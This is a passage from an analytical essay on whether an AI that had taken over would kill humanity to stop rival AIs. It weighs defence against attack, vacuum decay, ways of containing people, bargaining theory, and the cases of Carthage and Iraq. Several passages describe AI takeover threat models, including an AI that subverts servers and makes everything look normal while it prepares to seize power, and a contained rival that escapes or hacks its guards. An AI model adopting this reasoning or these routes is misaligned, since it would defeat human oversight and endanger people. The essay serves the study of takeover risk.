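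Pace accepted that the mismatch was enormous, but doubted that it made a small AI as harmless as a small army. A small army does little harm to a much larger one in a model of battle that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. If everyone can shoot at everyone, a billion soldiers who wipe out a hundred equally good ones lose about five millionths of one soldier. If they can fight only one at a time, they lose about a hundred, or one in ten million. Pace's doubt matters for attacks whose damage depends less on the attacker's size. A stolen password, for example, opens a network just as well for a thief with one computer as for a thief with a trillion.

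The ruling AI's own history is evidence for Pace's side, because it presumably began in a few data centres and defeated a humanity that owned nearly everything else. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman says that an AI attempting this would at first favour methods that need a lot of knowledge and few physical resources, such as hacking, designing a virus or bargaining with human factions. But those methods work for an AI that is cleverer than its opponents, and a rival built in containment would face something much cleverer than itself. It would therefore need a weakness that the ruling AI had missed in its own defences.

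### Does attack beat defence?

A small rival could do a lot of harm if weapons at the limits of technology favoured the attacker. Very little research exists on whether they would, and most of it concerns wars between stars or galaxies.

Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each fully developed by its own civilisation. The attacker has three kinds of weapon:

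- Lasers powered by a whole galaxy's stars arrive without warning, but the attacker has to aim using information that is millions of years old. A defender that keeps its property moving is very hard to hit.
- Projectiles at near light speed can steer towards their targets. But the defender only has to nudge them off course, which takes much less energy than launching them.
- Invasion ships have to slow down when they arrive, and their exhaust makes them visible for thousands of years.

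Wiblin concludes that a defender who has prepared should survive, and that the advantage grows with distance.

A rival on Earth would fight at very short range. Sunlight takes only eight minutes to reach Earth, so the rival could see exactly where the ruling AI's solar collectors were and fire at them. But the short range would hurt the rival more. Wiblin describes a civilisation confined to one planet as maximally vulnerable, because anyone can predict the planet's position billions of years ahead. The ruling AI could also spread its equipment across the Solar System, while the rival would have to start wherever its builders had hidden it.

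Shulman is less sure that defence wins. Attacks over long distances take a lot of resources, and even a grain of dust can destroy a ship travelling at near light speed. But a star gives out its energy over billions of years. An attacker could use a thousand years of one star's output to capture another, hold it for a billion years, and gain far more energy than it used. If the defender could use up the star's energy quickly, there would be less to capture. Shulman doesn't claim to know how these considerations balance. However, the attacker in this example already owns a star, and a rival on Earth would have far less energy to use.

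*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a 2025 post about dangers that could destroy a galaxy-sized civilisation, argues that attack has the advantage over defence. It points out that countries took thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. The post expects destructive technology to stay ahead, so that a hostile superintelligence could defeat a benevolent one, especially if the hostile one didn't care about its own survival. The post's author admits that most people who have discussed the question with them disagree. A comment under the post replies that a civilisation with even one swarm of solar collectors is practically invulnerable, unless our understanding of physics is badly wrong.

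Nuclear weapons show that destroying something can take far fewer resources than building it. But the countries that have them needed large industries to make them, and they aim them at cities, which can't move. A ruling AI worried about a similar weapon could keep copies of itself in many places. The rival would then have to find and destroy every copy before any could respond.

### Ways around the mismatch

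Self-copying machines could make up for a lack of factories. If one small machine could leave Earth, reach an asteroid and build copies of itself, the rival might grow where there were no guards. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* gives a 75% chance that such machines could end a galactic civilisation, and its author can't think of a defence against a probe that redesigns itself to get past whatever it meets. But a footnote concedes that machines already occupying a galaxy can destroy newcomers before they become a threat, and here those machines would be the ruling AI's. An escape into space would be most dangerous soon after the takeover, when many asteroids might still be unguarded.

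Subverting the ruling AI's systems would be faster for a rival than building new ones. Shulman particularly emphasizes cyberattacks because people supervise AI through software. An AI that took over the servers it ran on could make everything look normal while it prepared to seize power. A rival could use the same method on the guards. If it captured ten guards for every person, each using 100 watts, its power supply would rise 800,000-fold, from 10 megawatts to 8 terawatts. That would still be only about one part in fifty trillion of the Sun's output.

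The harm would be much greater if the ruling AI's other systems shared the flaw that let the rival break into the guards. The ruling AI could reduce this danger by treating everything near people as expendable. It might accept only short, fixed-format reports from Earth, never run a program that came from there, and use designs elsewhere that differ from those near people. These precautions should be practical, because the ruling AI needs very little from Earth. I expect subversion to be the most dangerous of the ordinary methods, because it depends least on the attacker's size.

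If the ruling AI is a group of AIs, a rival might also find an ally among them. Shulman expects an AI attempting a takeover to offer technology and other advantages to countries that help it, much as the conquistadors found local allies. But a rival with a ten-trillionth of the group's resources would have little to offer a dissatisfied member, except perhaps knowledge of a weakness the member hadn't found. A faction strong enough to overthrow the others probably wouldn't need human help. The more plausible danger is that a faction would deliberately let humans build a rival in order to weaken the others without taking the blame.

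Finally, a rival that couldn't win might demand something in return for not doing damage. If it threatened to wreck a few installations, the ruling AI would give up no more than those installations were worth, and it might give up nothing in order to discourage further threats. Extortion would be a serious problem only if a small rival could credibly threaten to destroy everything.

### Vacuum decay

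The best-known candidate for such a threat is the vacuum collapse that one commenter in the 2022 exchange wanted the drones to prevent, which physicists usually call *vacuum decay*. According to modern physics, even empty space contains fields, including the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. These fields have settled into a low-energy state, but it may not be the lowest possible. If it isn't, our vacuum is *metastable*, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. A strong enough disturbance could tip a small region into the lower state. The change would then spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, however small the device that started it.

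Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) contacted 105 experts for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* and received answers from 20. On average, the experts gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is metastable and, if it is, an 18.8% chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Multiplying the averages gives about 9%, but hardly any of the experts held that view, since eleven of the 20 answered zero on the second question and five answered 90% or more.

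Four of those who answered zero argued that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, it would already have happened somewhere in the universe's long and violent history. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) suggests a gap in this argument. Assuming the vacuum is metastable, the paper finds that collisions between a few cosmic rays could not trigger its decay. A suitable process would have to involve many particles at once, and cosmic rays have never collided in that way. We can therefore infer little from their harmless collisions about whether a machine designed to trigger decay could do so.

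A machine that could trigger vacuum decay would be extremely hard to build. The physicists who thought it possible suggested artificial black holes or a particle accelerator as wide as the Sun. Stone and colleagues report that these physicists generally expected serious difficulties even for a civilisation with a galaxy's resources. A rival able to build an accelerator of that size would already have escaped its containment. It would also need a reason to use the machine, because vacuum decay would destroy whatever the rival valued. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that an AI might have such a reason if somebody created it to end suffering on an enormous scale by destroying everything.

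The ruling AI would probably face little risk from vacuum decay, but it couldn't dismiss the possibility, because a severity of 100% would make even a very small chance matter. Much would depend on whether it understood physics well enough to settle the question, which twenty human experts could not.

### Expansion and the falling stakes on Earth

The damage a rival could do also depends on when it appears. While the ruling AI occupies only the Solar System, a rival that captured the Solar System would take the AI's whole future. Once the AI has sent ships to other stars at close to the speed of light, a new rival on Earth can't overtake them, though it could overtake slower ships. A rival that sets out a thousand years later at the same speed will reach every star a thousand years after the ruling AI, which will have spent that time building defences. A radio warning would also arrive before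 the rival.

Here is a simple example. Suppose a rival could always wreck everything within 100 light-years of Earth before the ruling AI stopped it. Suppose also that the ruling AI already occupies that region at the start, and that its territory then grows outwards in every direction at nearly the speed of light. After t years, the territory is a sphere with a radius of 100 + t light-years. If the ruling AI values all regions of space equally, the share it would lose to a rival is

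severity = (100 / (100 + t))³

The severity falls from 100% at the start to 12.5% after a century and less than 0.1% after a thousand years. Summed over every future year, it equals fifty years at full severity. With a constant yearly hazard h, the total expected loss over an endless future is therefore 50h. If h is one in a billion, the loss is 5 × 10⁻⁸, even though rivals would keep appearing for ever.

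Our galaxy is a fairly flat disc, so after the first few centuries the number of stars in the AI's territory would grow more like the square of time than the cube, which would at most double the total. The severity would also stop falling once the ruling AI had occupied everything it could reach, but the AI can't permanently lose the same stars twice. The roughly 17,000 stars within 100 light-years of Earth are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ of those in the reachable universe, so an endless series of such rivals could add no more than that fraction.

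A far worse rival would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light and take everything it reached, as vacuum decay would. Even then, the amount it could take would shrink over time, because the universe is expanding. Every year some galaxies become so distant that nothing leaving Earth afterwards can ever reach them. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. Ships that had left early would already be heading for some of those galaxies, and a later attack from Earth could never catch them.

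In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) calculates how much of a civilisation's territory lies beyond such a horizon. If its ships travel at nearly the speed of light, colonies in seven-eighths of its final volume can never send a signal to the home galaxy. The same limit applies in the other direction, so nothing that leaves home after one of those colonies is founded can reach it.

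The table compares the two kinds of rival with one that could take everything no matter when it appeared. The table's assumptions are a constant hazard with no end date, no discounting, and an expansion that starts immediately.

| What a rival could take | Severity after 1,000 years | Expected loss at 10⁻⁹ per year | Expected loss at 10⁻¹² per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything within 100 light-years | 0.08% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
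| Everything that light from Earth can still reach | practically 100% | 83% | 0.5% |
| Everything, at any time | 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The difference between the first two rows depends on whether the ruling AI can stop a rival that has broken out, which matters far more than the length of the future. A comment under *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* makes a similar distinction, suggesting that probes flying apart at near light speed might reduce the risk of total extinction to zero, but a disaster could still destroy most of the future's value.

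Even in the second row, a very long future adds less risk than Pace's argument needs. For a small hazard, the expected loss over all time is about the same as for five billion years at full severity. In about 150 billion years, the Local Group, our galaxy and the 54 others bound to it by gravity, will be out of contact with the rest of the universe (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*). After that, the worst possible rival could take only the Local Group, which has roughly a billionth of the stars in the region that light from Earth can reach today. So nearly all of Pace's 10³⁶ years would add at most about a billionth to the ruling AI's expected loss.

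This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that cares mainly about one place. Olson quotes Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose goals concern only its home planet, but that still gathers resources from space to build ever stronger fortifications around it. If a rival took the planet, colonies in other galaxies wouldn't make up for the loss. Such an AI would also have a strong reason not to leave hostile humans there, though it might be willing to move them rather than kill them.

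An AI with more widely spread interests faces the most danger at the beginning. A rival could do severe damage before the AI's ships have left, and the hazard is probably also high while old chips and expertise survive. In the earlier example, the yearly hazard is one in ten thousand for the first century and 10⁻¹⁵ afterwards. If a rival could wreck everything within 100 light-years, the expected loss would be about 0.4% in the first century and about 10⁻¹⁴ in all the time after it.

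### Rivals of the ruling AI's own making

Colonizing space creates another source of rivals, because the ruling AI would have to send copies or successors of itself to run distant colonies and couldn't supervise them closely. Olson calculates that our galaxy could exchange at most about 2,770 messages with the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group before the expansion of space cut them off, and only about 70 with a more distant cluster of galaxies. Over such distances, a colony's goals could change long before the ruling AI found out.

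In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, one reader argued that a superintelligence would have more to fear from its own successors than from anything humans might build, because it would be much better than humans at designing new superintelligences and these might not share its goals. The reader thought human-built rivals would matter only if intelligence had a limit not far above the human level, which would stop the ruling AI from getting far ahead. Another commenter replied that the AI could have both problems at once.

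The reply is correct, since a bigger danger doesn't remove a smaller one. But the successors could easily be a much bigger danger. Suppose the ruling AI had colonies around 100 million stars, and each had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of turning against it. One would rebel about every ten thousand years. If humans produced a rival once in a billion years, there would be 100,000 rebellious colonies for every human-built rival, so killing everyone on Earth would hardly change the total. Each rebellious colony would also start with a star's energy and modern equipment.

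The ruling AI would need defences against rebellious colonies whether or not it spared humanity. Soares counted the effort of building defences as a reason to kill people instead. But an AI prepared to withstand a rebellious star system would already have built most of the defences it needs against a rival that humans put together in secret, which would be much weaker.

These defences might not help in two situations. Humans might build a mind so unlike the ruling AI's own successors that it attacked in a way nobody had prepared for. Or the ruling AI might have made its successors so reliably loyal that it saw no need for defences against them. Humans would then be the only likely source of rivals, and the ruling AI would have to decide whether to build defences just against rivals made by humans.

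## Could the danger be removed without killing everyone?

The ruling AI could make people unable to build a rival instead of preparing defences against one. Soares considers only monitoring as an alternative to killing people, but there are other ways to disarm them, and the AI could combine several.

| Measure | Main cost to the ruling AI | Remaining route to a rival | What is left of human life |
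|---|---|---|---|
| Taking away advanced chips | Guards, and sunlight for Earth | A hidden chip industry | Billions of people, living roughly as in 1970 |
| Destroying all industry | The same, plus growing food | Slow rebuilding | Village life, with mass starvation if the AI doesn't feed people |
| Shrinking the population | Centuries of waiting | The same routes, with fewer people trying | Ordinary lives, but far fewer of them |
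| Altering human abilities | Research, and checks on each newborn | Alterations that fail | People who may no longer be the same people |
| Sealed habitats | Building them and moving everyone | Whatever people can make from the materials inside | Bodies, families and culture, without the Earth |
| Running people as software | Computers | A flaw in the software | A simulated life |
| Storing people without running them | Almost nothing | Somebody restoring them | Nothing until the AI revives them |

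### Taking away the tools

One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks the AI would find it even easier to destroy all human technology than to kill everyone. People have hardly changed biologically in 200,000 years, and the commenter doubts that "8 billion cavemen" could build a superintelligence any time soon. But the commenter concedes that most of those people need a global supply chain to survive, so the result may be "just as bad for the majority".

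Taking away modern technology would be nearly as bad as elimination. The world had about a billion people in 1800, and probably no more than ten million before farming. If those numbers are roughly what the land can feed without machines, going back to the technology of 1800 would kill seven people in eight, and going back to the Stone Age would kill more than 99.8%. The ruling AI could prevent this by growing the food itself, which would take very little of its energy. People would then depend on it completely, and it could end a rebellion by withholding food.

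Taking only the advanced chips would do much less harm. The world of 1970 fed 3.7 billion people, although all its computers together did less arithmetic per second than a single H100. Another commenter thinks the AI could easily confiscate everyone's GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. In their view, there is only "a very narrow range of possibilities" in which it would kill people purely to prevent a rival. Somebody replied that a humanity unable to build AI would almost certainly be doomed anyway. That may be true if the cities and farms are in ruins, but the world of 1970 was not doomed even though it could not build AI.

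People could eventually relearn the lost skills and remake whatever the AI took, so it would still need guards.

### Fewer people, or different ones

A smaller population would make fewer attempts to build a rival. This would help most if all the guards shared a flaw, since a population a thousand times smaller would presumably stumble on it about a thousandth as often. Below a certain size, people also couldn't staff a chip industry even if nobody was watching.

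The AI could shrink the population without killing anyone. If it allowed each couple one child, the population would halve every generation and fall from eight billion to ten thousand in about 600 years. But most of these halvings would come after the dangerous first century.

The AI might instead change what people can think or want, for example by making them worse at mathematics or removing their desire to build thinking machines. This would address the threat from Pace's Ramanujan figure, whose ideas drones can't detect. Evolution might slowly restore the lost abilities, but the AI could check for that at each birth.

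If an AI removed the danger by changing people, it is doubtful whether the people themselves would survive. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI turns someone into "an extremely different person" without informed consent, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. In the comments, Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but similarly doesn't count it as sparing us if the AI then builds an optimised imitation of humanity.

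### Moving people

The AI could confine people to sealed habitats, underground or in space, without altering their minds or bodies. It would know what materials went into each habitat, so it could notice if a few kilograms of metal went missing. It couldn't do this if people were free to dig anywhere on Earth. It could also build the habitats far from anything valuable and keep the means to destroy them.

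Lifting eight billion people out of Earth's gravity would take less than a hundred-thousandth of a second of the Sun's output, even if 99% of the energy were wasted. Building them somewhere to live would take longer. But an AI that wanted to take the Earth apart would lose less by moving people than by leaving them there.

Greenblatt ranks the ways of keeping people alive by how much of the AI's resources they would use. Preserving the Earth would use the most, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Keeping people physically alive would use less, because the AI could put them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans and destroyed every other living thing. Keeping them only as *uploads*, or brain scans run as software, would use the least, perhaps a trillionth. An AI that cared about people only slightly might therefore save them without saving anything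 else on Earth.

### Uploads and permanent disempowerment

Vladimir Nesov makes the case for this kind of survival in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. "Permanent disempowerment" means that humanity survives and lives well, but with a tiny share of the universe that never grows much. Nesov argues that a superintelligence would have no practical use for people, and so no reason to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. It would have reason to withhold only matter and energy, which are limited even for a superintelligence. Nesov puts the chance of extinction at about 20%, and the chance that humanity gets a significant part of the universe at about 2%.

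Nesov also expects that keeping people healthy and harmless would take only a fraction of the resources set aside for them, so a humanity with a tiny share would need only a tiny amount of guarding. "Harmless" could mean that people lacked "direct access to the physical level of the world". Nesov adds that this doesn't require altering their minds so that they can't think about causing harm.

Uploading people would remove several of the dangers that are hardest to guard against. Uploaded people could design an AI and even run it in their simulated world, but it would depend on the ruling AI's computers and get only as much processing power as the ruling AI allowed. They couldn't build a computer from materials the guards had overlooked, because they couldn't touch anything physical. The ruling AI could also search their thoughts for plans, which drones can't do, and could pause the simulation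 while it investigated. The main risk left would be a software flaw that let a rival reach the ruling AI's other systems. Running the simulation on isolated machines would reduce that risk, but a superintelligence might still be wrong about its own software.

Nesov accepts that none of this works unless the AI cares about humanity at least slightly. One commenter calls the balance "very fragile", because an AI that valued people a little less would let them die out, and one that valued them a little more would share power with them. Another points out that an impatient AI might use up the living world before it had learnt to upload anyone. Nesov replies that a stingy enough AI could skip uploading and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs playing the members of the first human society. This would preserve what Nesov calls the future of humanity but kill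 everyone now alive.

### Storage

An AI that could scan people could keep the scans without running them. Nobody knows how much data a scan would take, but if it took a million gigabytes, everybody's scans would weigh about 40 tonnes when stored in DNA at a density researchers have already reached. The AI could also freeze people. Nesov doubts that anyone could literally revive a frozen brain, but thinks a superintelligence could work out the mind from the positions of the brain's molecules. A commenter objects that the result would be more like a twin than the same person.

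People in storage can't plot against the ruling AI, so killing them would make it safer only by removing the chance that someone else, such as a disloyal faction of the AI's own group, would restore them. If the AI never revives them, they may be no better off than if they were dead, and Greenblatt counts even uploading as death if the person wouldn't accept it on reflection. But with people in storage, the AI could still change its mind and revive them. Soares expects an indifferent AI to kill us, but finds it plausible that it would first save people's brain states to sell to aliens.

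The AI could also store everyone during the most dangerous years. In the earlier example, where a rival could wreck everything within 100 light-years, a yearly hazard of one in ten thousand during the first century reduces the AI's expected value by about 0.4%. If it stored everyone at the start and revived them a thousand years later, a century at the same hazard would reduce that value by only about seven parts in a million, because most of its territory would be out of the rival's reach by then. The hazard would probably be lower too, since the old chips would be gone. Nesov similarly suggests digitising everyone at once and rebuilding their bodies when convenient, but so that the AI could start expanding without delay. Nesov estimates that the AI would lose a galaxy for every few years it waited.

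Storage is a serious problem for the fifth premise of the security argument, that no gentler option works as well as killing for the resources it takes. By scanning people and looking after a small archive, the AI would get nearly all the safety of killing them. An AI with no regard for people wouldn't spend even those resources. But if it had any reason to want people back, its security would hardly be a reason to destroy them.

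### Why a promise would not be enough

The ruling AI might not need any of these measures if people could promise never to build a rival. Political scientists have studied why such promises fail between states. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the observation that war destroys things both sides want, so there should be some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting, even when one side is much stronger.

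Suppose two states dispute land that yields 100 units of wealth a year. War would permanently reduce the yield to 80, and the winner would take all of it. The stronger state has a 90% chance of winning, so it can expect 72 a year from fighting, and the weaker state can expect 8. Both would do better if they avoided war and the stronger state took 80 and the weaker state 20.

But suppose the weaker state is growing, and from next year each side would have an even chance of winning. The growing state could then expect 40 a year from war, so it wouldn't accept less than 40 in peace. That would leave at most 60 for the other state, which can expect 72 a year by attacking now. The growing state could promise to keep to 80 and 20, but nobody could enforce that once it was strong. Even if it handed over all 100 this year, by the fourth year the other state would be worse off than if it had attacked.

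This is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war but at least one can't be trusted to keep it. It can arise even when neither side is mistaken about the other or unusually aggressive. Fearon points out that the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects an invasion.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power explain several apparently different kinds of war. For states that care about the long run, war follows in a case like this one when

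(shift in the chance of winning) × (share that survives a war) > (share that war destroys)

In the example, the shift is 40 percentage points, and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than the 0.2 that war destroys. If the weaker state's chance rose only from 10% to 30%, the result would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is less than 0.2, and peace could last.

### From states to AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to the period before any takeover, when AIs and humans might have roughly equal power. Humanity is the declining side in that period because AI systems improve with more data and computation, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may learn to improve themselves. Goldstein considers sudden jumps especially dangerous, because rational opponents can often adjust to gradual change by bargaining. The obvious compromises would also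 shift power. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would weaken itself, and humans who let AIs improve themselves would give up some of their own advantage.

Goldstein adds two other likely causes of conflict. Humans and AIs may disagree about who would win a war, since AI abilities are hard to measure and no such war has ever been fought. The two sides may also lack shared limits that could stop a war from escalating. Human armies often spare each other's cities because both sides have cities to lose, but AIs may have neither cities nor civilians.

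Goldstein leaves out AIs much stronger than humanity. Bargaining models don't apply to "humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less and less by fighting as the gap in power grows. The same reasoning makes human promises look even weaker after a takeover. The ruling AI would now have something to lose, and humans might grow stronger by building a rival. If eliminating them destroyed almost nothing the AI valued, the right-hand side of Powell's condition would be close to zero, and even a slight rise in humanity's chances would justify an attack. The promise would also have to bind people who hadn't been born when it was made, and one small group could break it for everyone.

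Containment removes the need to trust a human promise. In Fearon's account, states can't rely on each other to keep agreements because no third party can enforce them. The ruling AI could enforce the terms itself, so it wouldn't matter whether people meant to keep them. Fearon also notes that a rising state may have reason to give up some sources of its new strength, since this can prevent an attack. People who surrendered their chips would be doing the same. As long as containment worked, power would never shift toward people, and the AI would have no reason to strike first. If containment might fail, the AI's decision would again depend on how reliable its guards were.

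Powell describes another reason for war that containment doesn't remove. Deterring an enemy for ever may cost more than defeating it once. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship, and that America might have to consider starting the war at the best moment. Soares similarly compares killing people with monitoring them. But Eisenhower feared a burden heavy enough to change how Americans lived, whereas the ruling AI's guards would use a negligible share of its energy. Such a small burden would be a reason to kill people only if the AI would lose even less by killing them.

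The AI would also have trouble making promises that people believed. It might promise safety to people who cooperated, but nobody could punish it for breaking its word. People who expected the AI to kill them eventually would have little to lose by trying to build a rival, so their distrust could increase the danger that containment was supposed to reduce.

### Carthage

Rome had defeated Carthage twice by 201 BC. The peace treaty took away all of Carthage's war elephants and all but ten of its warships, barred it from making war without Rome's permission, and required it to pay 10,000 talents of silver over fifty years. Carthage paid and became a rich trading city again. According to Dickinson College Commentaries, this revival stirred fear and greed in Rome. Rome was content to profit from Carthage's success while the payments lasted. The payments ended in 152 BC, and the senator Cato began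 to press for war.

A Carthaginian attack on the neighbouring Numidians gave Rome its excuse for war, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Third Punic War*. The Carthaginians tried to save themselves by obeying every order. They sent hostages. Then, according to Appian's *Punic Wars*, written about three centuries later, they handed over 2,000 catapults and armour for 200,000 men. In Appian's account, the Roman consul told them the rest of his terms only after that: they had to give up the city, which Rome would raze, and settle at least ten miles from the sea.

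The Romans presented this as a mild demand, arguing that Carthage was its people, not its ground, and that the people could choose a new site and live under their own laws. One could argue much the same for moving humanity into a sealed habitat. In Appian's account, the Carthaginians declared war the same day and freed their slaves. They turned temples into workshops, made hundreds of weapons a day, and held out until 146 BC, when the Romans destroyed the city and sold the survivors into slavery.

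Rome had some reason to fear Carthage, because a rich city could buy or make new weapons, and Carthage did so as soon as it had to. But Carthage was no longer a match for Rome. Kosmos Society's *The Punic Wars Part III* quotes the historian Adrian Goldsworthy, who has no doubt that Rome deliberately provoked the war. By demanding more after each concession, the Romans also taught the Carthaginians that obedience wouldn't save them, and a disarmed people who might have accepted their losses then fought for three years.

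At the end of the previous war, a Roman senator in Appian's history argued against any treaty with Carthage. He said the Carthaginians would always find an excuse to break it, so Rome should make them surrender unconditionally, take their weapons, and treat anything it gave them as a favour. He wanted to contain Carthage rather than rely on its promises. Rome chose a treaty instead. Carthage kept its own government, wealth and workshops, so Rome had reason to worry about how it might use them.

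### Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its long-range missiles and its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Inspectors searched the country, and trade sanctions were supposed to last until Iraq complied. Iraq concealed much of what it had. It also destroyed many weapons in secret that summer, without keeping proper records. It admitted only in 1995 that it had put biological agents into weapons. By then, other governments had good reason to assume that whatever Iraq couldn't account for was still hidden.

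The inspectors left in 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and returned in November 2002. They had found no stockpiles by March 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found a few old chemical shells but no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. It also concluded that the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, wanted to be able to restart some programmes after sanctions ended, and had let doubts about his weapons persist partly to deter Iran.

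Inspections and sanctions had largely disarmed Iraq, but they hadn't reassured its enemies. Even a perfect inventory couldn't have shown what Saddam Hussein would do in ten years. Iraq also had reason to doubt that disarming would end the sanctions, because American officials had suggested in the 1990s that they would stay as long as he was in power. That gave Iraq less reason to cooperate, and its refusals made it look guilty.

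### How far the comparison goes

Both winners feared what the loser might become more than what it was, and decades of weakness didn't remove the fear. A ruling AI could fear humanity in the same way, since humanity once built a superintelligence. But much of what went wrong in Iraq came from poor information. If guards had watched the weapons being destroyed, nobody would have needed the missing records. The ruling AI could watch everything it took from people and count every chip. But an inventory wouldn't rule out ways of building a rival that the AI had never thought of, so it could still worry about those.

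The defeated states also had means of resistance that a contained humanity would lack. A Carthaginian general had more than 20,000 men outside the city when Rome disarmed it, and Iraq still had an army and a government that could obstruct inspectors. The winners had motives besides security. Romans stood to gain land and plunder, and some American officials hoped to turn Iraq into a democracy.

Both wars were hard on the winners. Rome needed a three-year siege, and the United States lost thousands of soldiers in Iraq and spent far more than inspections would have cost. If fear of revival could outweigh losses like these, it might more easily lead an AI to kill everyone if it could do so in a day. But an AI that reasoned well might not repeat the United States' mistake about Iraq of treating missing evidence as proof of a threat.

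Containment ended badly for Carthage and Iraq, but other defeated powers fared differently. Germany evaded the limits placed on its army after 1918 and started another world war within 21 years, which shows that the fear of revival can be justified. After 1945, the Allies occupied Germany and Japan, disarmed them, and changed how they were governed. The Western Allies later helped West Germany and Japan rearm because they wanted partners against the Soviet Union. A ruling AI that no longer needed human labour would have little use for such partners.

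## How small must the remaining risk be for sparing humans to pay?

A ruling AI with no practical use for people might still spare them if it valued them enough to make up for the trouble and danger of keeping them. To weigh these against each other, let everything the AI expects to achieve be worth 1, and measure each gain or loss as a share of that total. The comparison needs five quantities:

- *v*, the value the AI puts on living humans, including anything others would give it for keeping them alive
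- *c*, what it loses by keeping and watching them, including any delay to its other plans
- *R*, the cumulative risk of a damaging rival, which is a probability rather than a share
- *L*, the severity, so that R × L is the expected loss to a rival
- *k*, the cost and risk of killing everyone

If the AI spares people, it can expect 1 + v − c − R × L. If it kills them, it can expect 1 − k. Sparing them is therefore better when

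v > c + R × L − k

and the largest risk the AI would accept is (v + k − c) / L.

### Three cases

Suppose the AI values living humans at a billionth of its total (v = 10⁻⁹), loses a trillionth by keeping them (c = 10⁻¹²), and could kill them without losing or risking anything (k = 0). If a rival would take everything (L = 1), the AI would accept a cumulative risk of just under one in a billion, as in the earlier examples. If a rival would take only a millionth of what the AI has (L = 10⁻⁶), it would accept a risk of about one in a thousand.

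If the AI doesn't value humans at all, v is 0, and it does better by killing them whenever c or R is above zero. Better guards couldn't save people from this AI, because even perfect guards would use some energy.

The table gives these limits as yearly hazard rates, again with c at a trillionth and k at zero, for two kinds of rival from the earlier sections. One could wreck everything within 100 light-years of Earth while the AI's territory kept growing, and the other could take everything at any time until the Sun died.

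| Value the AI puts on humans | Highest yearly hazard if a rival could wreck 100 light-years | Highest yearly hazard if a rival could take everything |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandth | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| A millionth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| A billionth | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| A trillionth or less | None | None |

If humans made up a thousandth of everything an AI valued, it could tolerate a rival emerging every 50,000 years on average, provided it could always stop the rival within 100 light-years. If a rival could take everything, the same AI would need guards that failed less than once every five trillion years.

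The security motive changes the outcome only when v + k is between c and c + R × L. Below that range, the AI would kill people to save resources or time even if they could never build a rival. Above it, the AI would spare them despite the danger. If c is a trillionth of the AI's total and the expected loss to rivals is a billionth, the range runs from a trillionth to about a billionth. If better guards cut the expected loss to a trillionth, the range would run only from one trillionth to two.

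The AI would also have several ways of sparing people, each with its own v, c and R. Storing everyone in an archive involves almost no risk, but an AI that liked having people around might value that much less than a living population. It would choose killing only if killing beat every option for sparing them.

### Christiano, Soares and Yudkowsky

Christiano's reply to Soares gives upper limits for two of the five quantities, a trillionth for c and one in a billion for R. At those limits, an AI that valued humans at slightly more than a billionth of its total value would spare them, even if serious trouble from humans meant losing everything. Christiano therefore argued in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that "even tiny preferences one way or the other" would decide the matter, and complained that the post never discussed whether an AI would have any.

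For comparison, Christiano put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment, and would probably spend more on helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. But an AI could also have a tiny preference against humans. In that case v would be negative, and the AI might kill them even if keeping them alive took no resources and posed no risk.

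Christiano's figures, taken at their upper limits, are also compatible with the security argument. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is an expected loss a thousand times larger than giving up a trillionth of one's resources, so the risk of a rival could be a much stronger reason to kill people than the resources needed to keep them alive. The two reasons would be equally strong if a rival took a thousandth of what the AI had. Christiano spoke only of the AI being "seriously inconvenienced", which suggests it would lose much less than everything.

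Soares's post is about an AI whose v is zero, and the inequality supports the post's conclusion unless killing has drawbacks or risks of its own. Soares also argues that v would probably be zero, because making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as solving all of *alignment*, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. The caring would have to last as the AI became far more capable and reconsidered its goals.

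In a separate exchange with Christiano, Soares granted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their wishes in exactly the right way. So the two disagree mainly about v. Christiano pointed out that humans are the only intelligent minds we can learn from, and that they seem willing to give more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures. It would be surprising if we could be confident that AIs would give a million times less.

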